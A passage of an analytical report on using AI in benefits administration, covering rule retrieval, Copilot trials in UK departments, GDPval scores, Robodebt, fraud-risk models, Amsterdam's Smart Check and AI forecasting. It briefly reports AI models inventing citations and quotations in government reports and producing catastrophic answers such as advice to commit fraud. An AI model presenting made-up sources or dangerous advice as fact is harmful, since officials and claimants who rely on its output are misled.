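Ward turns out to be a lodger who pays £100 a week. For housing benefit, the office ignores the first £20 of a lodger's weekly rent, and half of the rest if the rent includes meals, so Ward's £100 counts as £80 of income without meals and £40 with them. Under universal credit, which has replaced housing benefit for most tenants of working age, none of it counts. Once a tenant's income passes a set level, housing benefit falls by 65p for each extra pound, so the choice of rule can change her award by £52 a week.

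Office assistants usually look for rules using retrieval-augmented generation. The software splits the guidance into passages and converts each passage, along with the officer's question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and the model writes an answer from them. However, closeness in meaning doesn't show whether a passage legally applies to the case. A question about lodgers is close to the guidance for both benefits, and to last year's version as well as this year's. The office can avoid many such errors by filtering the passages by benefit and date before the search.

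An officer also needs to see which passage the model used. The British Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that agents working from a shared folder had difficulty identifying the exact documents they had used. If the model cannot identify the regulation, the officer has to find it herself, so the model's search saves her little time.

People have trouble with this step too. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that even in hand-coded systems, thousands of intersecting rules can be more than anyone can remember. A model that finds the right paragraph nine times out of ten could still help an officer who would otherwise rely on memory, provided she reads the paragraph.

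### Applying the rule

Once the facts and the rule are settled, a hand-coded calculator can work out the award more reliably and cheaply than a language model. The remaining task is to decide whether the facts fit the words of the rule. For example, the reduction for meals applies only if the tenant provides food that someone cooks or prepares in the home. A benefits office faces hundreds of small legal questions like whether a box of cereal left out each morning qualifies.

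In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt the model to decide more like a human judge.

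Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested GPT-5 on a dispute over which state's law should govern a car accident. In an earlier experiment, 61 federal judges had decided the same dispute. GPT-5 gave the answer that the researchers considered legally correct every time, and the judges gave it 52% of the time. Some of the judges were applying a flexible standard instead of a fixed rule, though, and may have thought it allowed answers that the researchers counted as wrong.

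The experiments suggest that models can apply a clear rule consistently in a benefits office once they have it. They are weaker evidence that models can handle whole claims, because the researchers supplied both the facts and the law. If a model applies the universal credit rule to a housing benefit claim, it will get the claim wrong even if it follows that rule perfectly.

In Posner and Saran's experiments, sympathy for the defendant was legally irrelevant, so ignoring it was correct. But when an official has discretion, the law often makes personal circumstances relevant. An officer deciding whether to recover an overpayment from a tenant with cancer, for example, is supposed to consider the cancer. The experiments don't show whether a model would consider it or give it the right weight.

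An office can test for this with pairs of files that differ in one detail. The system is biased if its recommendation changes when the only difference is the tenant's name or a sad story with no legal bearing on the claim. Adding a diagnosis that the law tells officers to consider should sometimes change the recommendation, and if it never does, the system has turned discretion into a fixed rule.

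Even when a harsh rule gives officers no discretion on paper, they sometimes soften it, for example by overlooking a form that arrived two days late. This helps articulate or likeable tenants more than others, which is a good reason to stop it. But if the rule was tolerable only because officers bent it, a system that applies it exactly will expose more people to its full effect. Someone with the power to change the rule then has to decide whether to add an exception.

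### Drafting the reasons

Office assistants help most with writing. In the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), users reported saving 1.3 hours each time they drafted a report or briefing, the largest saving for any task. Staff in legal and policy roles found the assistant less useful, and one explained that every word of a legal text has to be right. A decision letter is a legal text, because the tenant's appeal will start from what it says.

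Invented sources are the best-known failure. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to Australia's employment department on a computer system that penalises jobseekers. The report cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o model to prepare the report. A few months earlier, the White House had corrected its *Make America Healthy Again* report after the news site NOTUS found that it cited studies that did not exist.

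These failures are embarrassing partly because they are easy to prevent. A program can look up every regulation a letter cites and compare every quotation with the official text. It will catch a regulation that does not exist, but not a real one that is irrelevant to the case. For example, it will pass an accurate quotation of the universal credit rule on lodgers even if that rule does not apply.

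In a safer design, the calculator records the rules it applied and the figures it used, and the model only puts that record into plain English. The reasons in the letter then match how the award was calculated, which isn't guaranteed when the model writes its own explanation. An officer still has to write, or at least check, the paragraph about the cereal.

### Answering the applicant

A tenant may have questions before she applies, while she waits and after the letter arrives. South Korea's Ministry of the Interior and Safety has piloted AI Government24, which adds AI to the national portal where residents get certificates and apply for services. This is appealing because people think in terms of events, such as losing a job, while governments organise their websites by agency and form.

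Official error figures exclude some mistakes made at this step. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that having a lodger disqualifies her, she may never apply, so auditors will have no claim to check. An agency that tracks only completed conversations or user ratings would also miss the error, since she may have found the answer clear and polite. Researchers posing as tenants with known entitlements would catch such errors.

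Questions about an open claim are riskier, because the system needs access to the file and the tenant may act on its answers. A tenant told that her payment will arrive on Friday may count on it for rent due on Saturday. A cautious office would let the system report only what the case record contains, and have a person answer any question about what the tenant should do.

### What the Copilot trials found

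British government departments have published three evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The trials all began in the autumn of 2024, so they tested older models than those on sale now.

The Government Digital Service gave licences to 20,000 officials in twelve organisations for three months. Towards the end, 7,115 of them answered a survey that asked how much time they saved each day, with options from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts used the middle of each range, counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes, and reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day. That would be about 6% of a working day, or 13 days a year. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving.

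The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial but ran its own evaluation of its thousand licences. About 70% of licence holders were volunteers and the rest were a random sample. About a third returned a one-week diary recording each task, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The evaluators subtracted time wherever someone had not used the output, or had done the task only because Copilot was there. This adjustment cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and scheduling took 0.6 hours longer with Copilot than without.

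The evaluators also watched six users and five non-users do some of the same tasks and scored the accuracy of the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |
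| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |

So few people took part that one skilled spreadsheet user could account for the Excel result. Still, time alone is a poor measure, since Copilot users finished the slides faster but much less accurately. In the diaries, 22% of respondents reported that Copilot had presented false or misleading information as fact, and another 11% were unsure whether it had.

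The two evaluations disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both found that people felt they saved time. The department found no robust evidence that this had made staff more productive, but it collected little data on productivity because that was not a key aim. Colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement. Some users spent the saved time on policy work, while others used it for training or a lunchtime walk.

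The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) has the strongest design of the three because it includes a comparison group. It compared the answers of 1,716 users with those of 2,535 colleagues without a licence, adjusting for factors such as job and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Staff got licences by volunteering or through colleagues and managers, so the adjustment may not have fully removed the difference in enthusiasm between the groups. The department had no measurements from before the trial, and all the times are self-reported.

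None of these trials counted completed claims. The Department for Work and Pensions left frontline staff out of its trial, including those in Jobcentres, whose work is most like processing housing benefit. Even if an officer saves 19 minutes a day on email, a tenant may wait just as long for her money because her claim can't proceed until she sends a missing page. A useful trial would assign the assistant to teams at random and compare how many claims they finish, how long tenants wait and how many awards are wrong.

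### GDPval and government jobs

GDPval, which covers 44 occupations in nine sectors, comes closer to testing whole pieces of work. The 47.6% score that Hobbs and colleagues cite is Claude Opus 4.1's 2025 result on this test. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own jobs, and others in the same occupation compared unlabelled results. In the government sector, the strongest models came close to parity with professionals and did better than in most other sectors.

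By April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are OpenAI's own figures and cover all occupations together. Newer models appear on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which ranks them by Elo, the rating system used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. A lead of d points means an expected score of

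1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

in a direct comparison, so ten points amount to about 51%. Each rating also has a margin of about 26 points, which leaves the three models practically level. The ratings compare models with each other and give no percentage against human experts. They also cannot be set beside ratings published on the older scale, which Artificial Analysis (2026) re-anchored in September 2026.

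It is less clear how much of this applies to a benefits office. The government occupations in GDPval include compliance officers, social workers and administrative managers, but not the officials who decide benefit claims. The public set has five tasks for each occupation, so the government result depends on about 25 tasks. GDPval also leaves out work that needs personal data, an organisation's own software, unwritten knowledge or conversations with other people. Deciding a housing claim usually needs all four.

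The test is more informative about the time spent checking a model's work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. The model saves the expert time only if its success rate exceeds the ratio of checking time to working time, which here is 109/404, or 27%. GPT-4o succeeded in 12.5% of cases and would have slowed experts down, while GPT-5, at 39%, would have made them 1.12 times as fast.

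If review time stayed the same, a success rate of 84.9% would make the expert about 2.3 times as fast. A model that never failed would make her only 3.6 times as fast, because she would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each result. Beyond a certain point, an office gains more from quicker checking than from a better model. It could speed up checking by automating checks of payslips and citations, or by reviewing only a sample of claims, though with sampling some tenants would receive decisions nobody has read.

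These gains may also be overestimated. OpenAI estimates that the median task in GDPval's public set took five hours, but *Joules-to-GDP* estimates 2.34 hours. If the average task time is too long by the same proportion and the review time is right, the model has to succeed in about 58% of cases before using it and checking its work saves time, and GPT-5 would have slowed the expert down.

Average scores also don't show how bad the worst failures are. Other experts reviewed the attempts that GPT-5 lost to the human expert and rated about 3% of them as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as advice to commit fraud. These made up roughly 2% of all its attempts. The experts rated most of the losing attempts as usable, or even as better than the human's work. A benefits office can tolerate a clumsy sentence in a letter, but not a letter that wrongly tells a tenant to leave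 her home.

### The same claim in four versions of 2030

The four OECD scenarios for 2030 would change the steps of the tenant's claim by different amounts. The table is an interpretation, since the OECD did not apply its scenarios to housing benefit.

| Step | Progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts | Reads payslips; the officer looks for gaps | Flags most gaps and contradictions | Asks for missing papers and follows up over weeks | Investigates as well as the best officer |
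| Finding the rule | Suggests passages for the officer to confirm | Usually picks the right benefit and date | Keeps the office's guidance current and reports conflicts | Finds faults in the rules and proposes repairs |
| Applying the rule | The calculator does the sums; the officer judges the rest | Proposes an answer on the lodger's meals | Handles whole batches within set limits | Matches or surpasses officers on disputed points |
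| Drafting reasons | A draft that needs line-by-line checking | A draft that needs light editing | Finished letters, with checks on a sample | Reasons that anticipate likely appeals |
| Answering the tenant | General information | Answers about her own claim, with difficult calls passed on | Manages routine contact until the claim is closed | Also conducts sensitive interviews |

The largest practical difference is between the "progress slows" and "progress continues" scenarios. If progress slows, tenants gain mainly from shorter queues and fewer small mistakes. If it continues, the office has to know the system's error rate on each kind of claim before letting it complete claims that no officer has opened.

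Better models do not remove every obstacle. In any scenario, the bank statement does not show whether Ward gets breakfast, so a person or a system has to ask. An office with records in three incompatible databases will also get less from a 2030 model than an office with clean data gets from a 2026 model.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a standard warning about automation in benefits, although it involved no deep learning. From 2016 the government compared the fortnightly income people had declared to Centrelink, its benefits agency, with their annual income in tax office records. If the two did not match and the person failed to explain the difference, the system could divide the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and calculate a debt from the result. The automated scheme reached about 20,000 discrepancies a week, roughly as many as officers had previously looked into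 each year.

A simplified example shows the error. Suppose the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A student claims it for 13 fortnights while she has no income, then stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13. She owes nothing. But her annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income her benefit would have been lower by

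0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $425

a fortnight, so the system claims 13 × 425 = $5,525 from her.

Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but students and casual workers rarely do. It can also miss real overpayments. Someone who claims all year and earns $300 one fortnight and nothing the next averages $150 a fortnight. If she never declared the wages, she received $75 too much in each fortnight she worked, but the formula finds no debt because it uses her average.

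Australian law required the agency to assess income fortnight by fortnight, so an average could not by itself prove a debt. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that the plan would need new legislation. In November 2019 the government conceded that an average was not enough, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, a benefit recipient. (Deloitte's report attributed its invented quotation to the judgment in this case.) When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

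A system like Robodebt's is hand-coded in Rystrøm and colleagues' typology. Its code did what its designers intended, so the scheme is weak evidence that a language model would make mistakes. It is much better evidence of what happens when an agency automates a bad rule and leaves hundreds of thousands of people to prove it wrong.

A good modern model could have prevented many of the false debts if the agency had used it to establish the facts. It could have read payslips and bank statements, assigned each wage to the right fortnight and shown that the student's job began after her benefit ended. It could also have written to employers for records that people no longer had. If the agency had given a model the legislation and asked whether an average proves a debt, one that follows the law as strictly as GPT-5 did for Posner and Saran might well have answered no.

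But the government already had that answer from its own lawyers and went ahead. It wanted the savings, and collecting evidence for each fortnight would have cost money and reduced the number of debts. If officials had told a model to average the income, its reliability in following rules would have been little protection, because it might have followed the department's instruction as readily as the statute. Testing accuracy would not have helped either if the testers had treated the averaged figures as correct.

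A better model might even have made the scheme harder to stop. It could have sent every recipient a clear, courteous letter explaining the averaged figures and answered their questions at any hour. People given a convincing explanation are probably less likely to look for a lawyer, and it took a court case to make the government concede that the averaged debts were unlawful.

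## Predicting need, fraud and risk

Robodebt treated unexplained discrepancies as debts. Many fraud units use software more cautiously. A model scores each claim for the risk that something is wrong, and officers investigate the claims with the highest scores. How often they find anything depends on how good the model is and on the base rate, which is the share of all claims that are irregular.

### Rare irregularities and false alarms

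Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 housing claims are irregular and the other 98,000 are sound. A model that catches 80% of the irregular claims and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones will flag 1,600 irregular claims and 9,800 sound ones. Only 14% of the flagged claims are irregular.

A better model catches 90% of the irregular claims and clears 99% of the sound ones. It flags 2,780 claims, and about 65% of them are irregular. In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of irregular claims that a model catches and f the share of sound claims that it flags, then the irregular share of flagged claims is

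s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)).

Nearly all the improvement comes from clearing more sound claims. If the first model caught 90% of irregular claims instead of 80%, but still cleared 90% of sound ones, the irregular share of flagged claims would rise only from 14% to 16%. If it still caught 80% but cleared 99% of sound claims, the share would rise to 62%.

The difference affects what an officer may reasonably do next. In the earlier example, phoning the tenant was worthwhile only if the probability of an improper payment was above 30%. An average flag from the first model would not justify the call, while one from the second would justify phoning her but not stopping her payment.

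Even the first model is good. If the risk scores of sound and irregular claims follow bell curves of equal width, it scores a random irregular claim higher than a random sound one 93% of the time. The second model has to do so 99.5% of the time.

Dutch national authorities used an algorithm to build risk profiles for fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years they wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The accusations left families in debt, pushed some into poverty, and led the government to resign in 2021. A model that is usually wrong about the people it flags may be tolerable if an officer simply rereads the file, but it can ruin people if officials treat the flag as proof.

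### Judges, bail and missing outcomes

The best-known case for prediction comes from American courts, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. The decision depends largely on a forecast of whether the defendant will miss the court date or commit another crime. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on information such as the charge and the defendant's criminal record. The model was made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

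They then simulated letting the model decide. According to the summary in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024), this could have put up to 40% fewer people in jail before trial, with no increase in crime and smaller racial disparities. The city could instead have jailed as many people as before and cut crime by about a quarter.

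Researchers see what a defendant does only if a judge releases him. A judge may jail one of two men with identical records because that man seems agitated in court, which the file does not record. If the judge is right that he is more dangerous, a model that rates the two men as equally dangerous will underestimate the risk of releasing people whom judges have jailed.

Kleinberg and his co-authors got around part of this problem by comparing judges who receive similar cases but differ in leniency. In a simplified version, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers use the model to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the strict judge's 80. Because they know how all 90 behaved, they don't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. This method works only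 for jailing more people than the lenient judge did. The estimate of 40% fewer people in jail involves releasing defendants whom judges had jailed, so it depends on stronger assumptions.

A benefits office has the same difficulty, because it usually learns whether a claim was irregular only if someone investigated it. If officers have always suspected tenants with lodgers, the files will contain many irregular claims from those tenants, even if other tenants make just as many mistakes. The office can correct for this by investigating some claims at random, but if 2% of claims are irregular, it would have to investigate 50 households on average to find one.

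### The Fragile Families Challenge

A large test of how well researchers can predict people's lives had a discouraging result. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams data from a study of 4,242 American families who had a child around the year 2000. The data included up to 12,942 variables on each family, mostly collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's grades, material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. They trained their models on the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers tested the models on families whose outcomes had been held back.

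The organisers measured success by

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the actual outcome, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average in the training data. A model that predicts the average for everyone scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, including eviction. At 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be if the team had predicted the average for every family. At 0.05 it is less than 3% smaller.

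A simple formula with four variables did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to what happened. For eviction, the large errors were for families who had been evicted, who are the families a housing office would want to find.

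This is consistent with the bail study, because a model can predict badly and still beat a judge who predicts worse or who treats similar defendants differently from day to day. Salganik and colleagues therefore recommend that policymakers compare a complex model with both a simple one and the experts who now make the decision, and ask whether any gain is worth the cost. Ideally, the comparison would use the agency's own records, since results from survey data may differ.

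### Errors that a better model can and cannot remove

Lundberg and colleagues explain poor predictions by splitting the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

Here X is everything in the file, Y is the outcome and f(X) is the model's prediction. The first part is irreducible error, which arises because people with identical files have different outcomes. The second is learning error, the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for people with that file. If 30% of tenants with a certain file are evicted, the best prediction for each of them is 30%. A larger neural network trained on the same files might get closer to 30%, but it cannot predict which of them will be evicted.

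To find out where irreducible error comes from, the researchers interviewed 40 families from the same study, many of them with children whose grades the best model had predicted badly. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy they call Charles, who was attending an online school. He got 1.75 because that term he worked in the basement and often played video games, which nobody could have recorded when he was nine. His grades recovered after his mother ended the basement arrangement.

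Other facts existed at the time but were missing from the data. One girl, Lola, did better than predicted, perhaps partly because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning while her mother was in trouble. Another girl, Hennessey, had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out.

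Collecting data on more people reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Collecting more facts about each person does reduce irreducible error, but it also makes learning harder because the model has more quantities to estimate. A model with 1,000 variables and an effect for every pair of them has 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the teams predicting grades had 2,121 children to learn from.

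Language models could help with both. They can read a caseworker's notes, which might mention Lola's neighbour, and they have already learned from their training text a good deal about how lives go. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) draw on that knowledge in *LifeSentence*. They write each event in a person's life as a short text record and train a 24-billion-parameter language model on the resulting biographies. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) found a similar method effective for predicting who would move house. The predictions in *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* were based on essays by British people born in 1958, so a person's own writing can evidently contain information that a form does not collect.

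Other recent results are much less encouraging. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) extended the question from six outcomes to hundreds. Even with detailed data on people over many years, accuracy was often low and machine learning improved little on a simple procedure. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title using data on a whole population, so a small sample cannot explain the result. An office trying to predict eviction or unemployment should therefore expect modest gains from a better model.

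Fraud control differs from these tasks because the claim is already irregular or sound when the model scores it. If a tenant has failed to declare a wage that appears in tax records, the office needs to match two records and check whose wage it is. A model that catches 90% of such claims and clears 99% of the sound ones seems achievable by 2030. The same accuracy does not seem achievable for claims involving a lodger who pays in cash and appears in no record, however good the model becomes.

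Progress may also come from cheaper checking. Suppose an AI agent reads the bank statements behind each of the 11,400 claims that the first model flags. If the agent clears 90% of the sound claims and keeps 95% of the irregular ones, 980 sound and 1,520 irregular claims remain. About 61% are then irregular, nearly the same share as with the better model. This assumes that the statements contain new evidence and that the agent does not repeat the first model's mistakes.

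### Objections that accuracy does not answer

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case against predictive optimisation, which means using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and making decisions about them from those predictions. They argue that such systems fail by the standards used to justify them, and that redesigning them does not easily fix the faults.

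A good prediction does not show that acting on it will help. Developers also often predict whatever is easy to measure. Police records, for example, contain arrests rather than crimes, so a model trained on them partly predicts where police will look. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) turns such concerns into questions for an agency to discuss before it builds a tool, starting with whether the data measure what the agency cares about.

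People also have trouble contesting a prediction. If an officer wrongly tells a tenant that she earned £400 in May, she can produce a payslip to correct him. If he tells her that people with her history often make mistakes, she has nothing to produce, because that may be true of the group even if she has made no mistake.

Supporters of prediction can answer that officials make forecasts anyway, often bad ones that nobody records. The bail study makes this a good argument when someone must decide now and the decision depends on the future. The argument is weaker for fraud control, where the office could find out what happened instead of estimating it.

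### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fraud model that would avoid the mistakes of the childcare scandal. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to replace the caseworker who first reads a welfare application and decides whether to send it to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, and they find nothing wrong with more than half of the applications they investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

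Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a glass-box model rather than a deep learning system. It combined 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, into a risk score and flagged scores above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Officials had labelled more than half of these cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Random investigations would have given a fairer sample. But if 3% of applications were irregular, finding 1,700 irregular ones would take about 57,000 investigations, and Amsterdam has only around 35,000 welfare recipients.

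In 2022 Amsterdam ran its welfare fraud model on recent applications and had experts recheck the ones it flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures of fairness.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
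| False discovery rate | Share of flagged people whose applications are sound | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | Share of people with sound applications whom the model flags | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group that the model wrongly flags | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate. The measures conflict because the groups have different base rates. The figures imply that officials considered 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating. A model that flagged half of these applications and 35% of the sound ones in each group would be wrong about 44% of the Dutch applicants it flagged, but only 32% of the non-Dutch ones. A perfect model would have no false positives in either group, but it would still flag a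 larger share of non-Dutch applicants. The base rates come from officials' judgements, so they may contain the bias that the city wanted to detect.

The city chose to measure bias by the false positive share, so that wrongful investigations would burden each group equally. By this measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag an applicant with a non-Western nationality as one with a Western nationality. The caseworkers it was meant to replace had the opposite bias, against Dutch people and women.

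The data scientists then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants with real errors and more to those without, and doing the reverse for Western applicants. This nearly eliminated the difference in false positive share between the two groups. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and the model became less fair to full-time parents, whom the city had not checked. In internal tests, the model was still 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

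From June to August 2023, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications worth investigating. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, which was the reverse of the first model's bias.

Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed the excess of flags, since irregular claims were heavily overrepresented in the model's training data. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though part of it may be chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men, a relative gap of 22% between their rate and that of 800 women would arise by chance about one time in six. The two published accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot, so the comparison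 between the model and caseworkers is uncertain.

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year of testing but conceded that the city could not rule out discrimination. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he could not have justified continuing with such bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias nobody had corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, regards going back as a decision in its own right, and he has a point. But the city found the model's faults after three months, which is much better than finding them after six years and 35,000 false accusations.

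A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had opposed the experiment from the start, calling it disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests it may be better to prevent fraud in the first place. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who had not applied.

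### When more caseworkers do more good

The great advantage of a model like the one de Zwart proposed is that a false alarm would lead to a wasted phone call instead of an investigation of an innocent person. Officials would still have to decide how much to spend on the model and how much on people to make the calls. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) offers a way to calculate this.

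Suppose an office wants to find the worst-off 20% of tenants and has enough staff to contact 20% of all tenants. It contacts those with the worst predictions. Let V be the share of the worst-off whom it reaches. The office can raise V by contacting more people or by improving the predictions, and the paper compares the two with a prediction-access ratio:

PAR = (gain in V from more capacity) / (gain in V from better prediction).

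If outcomes and errors follow bell curves and R² is 0.25, the office reaches about 44% of the worst-off tenants. Raising R² to 0.45 increases this to about 54%, while keeping the old model and contacting 40% of tenants increases it to about 69%. Using unrounded figures, the gain from extra capacity is about 2.4 times the gain from the better model, so hiring is the better investment unless it costs more than about 2.4 times as much.

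Better prediction matters most when R² is close to zero or close to one. Near zero, the office is contacting people almost at random, so even a crude model helps a lot. Near one, if capacity matches the size of the group in need, a further improvement identifies the last few people in that group. When R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the office can reach no more people than are in need, a small increase in capacity does at least as much good as an equal increase in R².

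Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested this on German administrative records of 274,515 jobseekers. They trained a model on people who lost their jobs in 2010 and 2011 and used it to predict how long people who lost theirs in 2015 would stay unemployed, with an R² of 0.15. About 15% of the spells lasted more than a year, which is Germany's definition of long-term unemployment. The employment service would reach 56% of the long-term unemployed if it contacted the 25% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells, compared with 25% if it chose the same number at random. It would have to contact about 40% of jobseekers to reach at least 75% of the long-term unemployed.

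This model would be far too inaccurate for detecting fraud. It identifies 56% of the people it is meant to find and correctly rules out only about 80% of the others, so it is much weaker than even the first model in the housing example. It is still useful for deciding whom to offer help, as long as a jobseeker who would soon have found work anyway loses nothing by getting a call from an adviser.

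The researchers also tried a decision tree four questions deep, small enough to fit on a sheet of paper. It identified 1% to 8% fewer of the people most at risk, depending on how many people the service could contact. The service could make up the difference by contacting somewhat more people, and a caseworker could use the tree to show any jobseeker why they had been chosen.

These results concern finding people, and assume that the help they get is worth having. They also compare equal steps in capacity and R², which may differ greatly in price. Contacting 40% of tenants instead of 20% might mean doubling the staff, while a new model might cost a city very little by 2030. But an R² of 0.45 may be unachievable at any price, since the best of 160 teams managed about 0.2 for hardship. AI can also make capacity cheaper. If software reads the payslips and drafts the letters, officers have more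 time to phone tenants, and those calls may find more people in trouble than a better risk score would.

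## Forecasting events and choosing policies

A government deciding whether to build a reservoir may not know what it can do or what it wants, whereas a housing office choosing which tenants to phone knows its options and roughly knows its goal. Suppose a dry region expects to run short of water in the 2040s, and its water authority proposes to flood a valley where sixty families live. Engineers disagree about how much water the region will need. Economists disagree about whether higher charges would cut demand enough to make the reservoir unnecessary, and residents disagree about whether a secure supply is worth losing the valley. A proposal to change a tax leads to much the same disputes.

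The authority has to forecast what will happen regardless of its choice, think of options, estimate what each would change, and weigh the results against one another. AI has made its clearest progress in forecasting, where predictions can eventually be checked against events.

### How AI systems forecast

The forecasts here concern public events, such as whether parliament will pass a water bill by December, not the lives of individual tenants. An AI forecaster is usually a general language model run by software that guides it through a series of research steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the leading system of July 2026, built by the company Cassi AI. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, turns these into search queries and filters the results by relevance and date. Several models then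 make forecasts, and another language model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

The instructions can be simple. The forecasting site Metaculus instructs its own test bots to note how much time is left and what would happen if nothing changed, then to describe one scenario that leads to a "no" and one that leads to a "yes". The instructions also include a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

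Combining forecasts from different models helps only if the added models forecast well. In Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, teams of two to ten of the best bots did about equally well, and larger teams did worse.

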